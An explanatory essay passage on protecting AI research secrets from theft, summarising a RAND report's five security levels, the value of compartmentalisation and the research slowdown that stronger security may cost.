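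Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in conversation at a party. By contrast, a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise. The security experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal things at conferences or in casual conversation.

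A stolen insight can also be worth more than stolen weights, because it can improve every model the thief trains afterward. A thief without the means to use it could still sell it to someone better equipped.

The RAND report describes five levels of protection, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
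|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic monitoring of devices and networks | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated networks, strict travel rules, two people needed for the most sensitive access | Changes how the company works |
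| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site | Security takes priority over convenience |

The main principle is to divide information into compartments so that nobody knows everything. At level 2, this is an informal habit. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so even a planted spy should reach only one. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is particularly awkward for AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

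### What the upper levels would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that levels 4 and 5 would fundamentally change how a company operates, but they do not estimate how much research would slow down. Their experts disagreed sharply about measures that would hurt productivity. Neither side denied the need for strong security or its expense, but they differed over whether a given company's secrets were worth it. They also disagreed about physical protections such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most of the experts from intelligence work thought these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

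The 20 experts were better placed to judge security than research. Only one listed AI research as a field of expertise, while four each listed security engineering and security leadership. AI researchers might have given a clearer idea of the effects of no longer discussing half their work with colleagues.

Aschenbrenner's example of a 10 percent slowdown gives a sense of the stakes for a single company. Over a year it would lose about five weeks of progress:

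0.10 × 52 = 5.2 weeks

Five weeks is nearly a third of a four-month lead. The loss would be smaller if the company's rivals depended on copying it, since they would slow down too. A competitor in the same city that spent nothing on security would gain the full five weeks.

Whether the protection is worth this much depends on an insight's "shelf life", RAND's term for how long it stays useful and how soon someone else finds it. Some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks. The lower levels of protection are cheap enough to make sense whatever the shelf life, and many companies may already meet them.

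Level 5 requires special buildings, government vetting and separate suppliers for different compartments, and these can take years to arrange. A company that expects to need Level 5 therefore has to start long before it knows which ideas it will want to keep secret.
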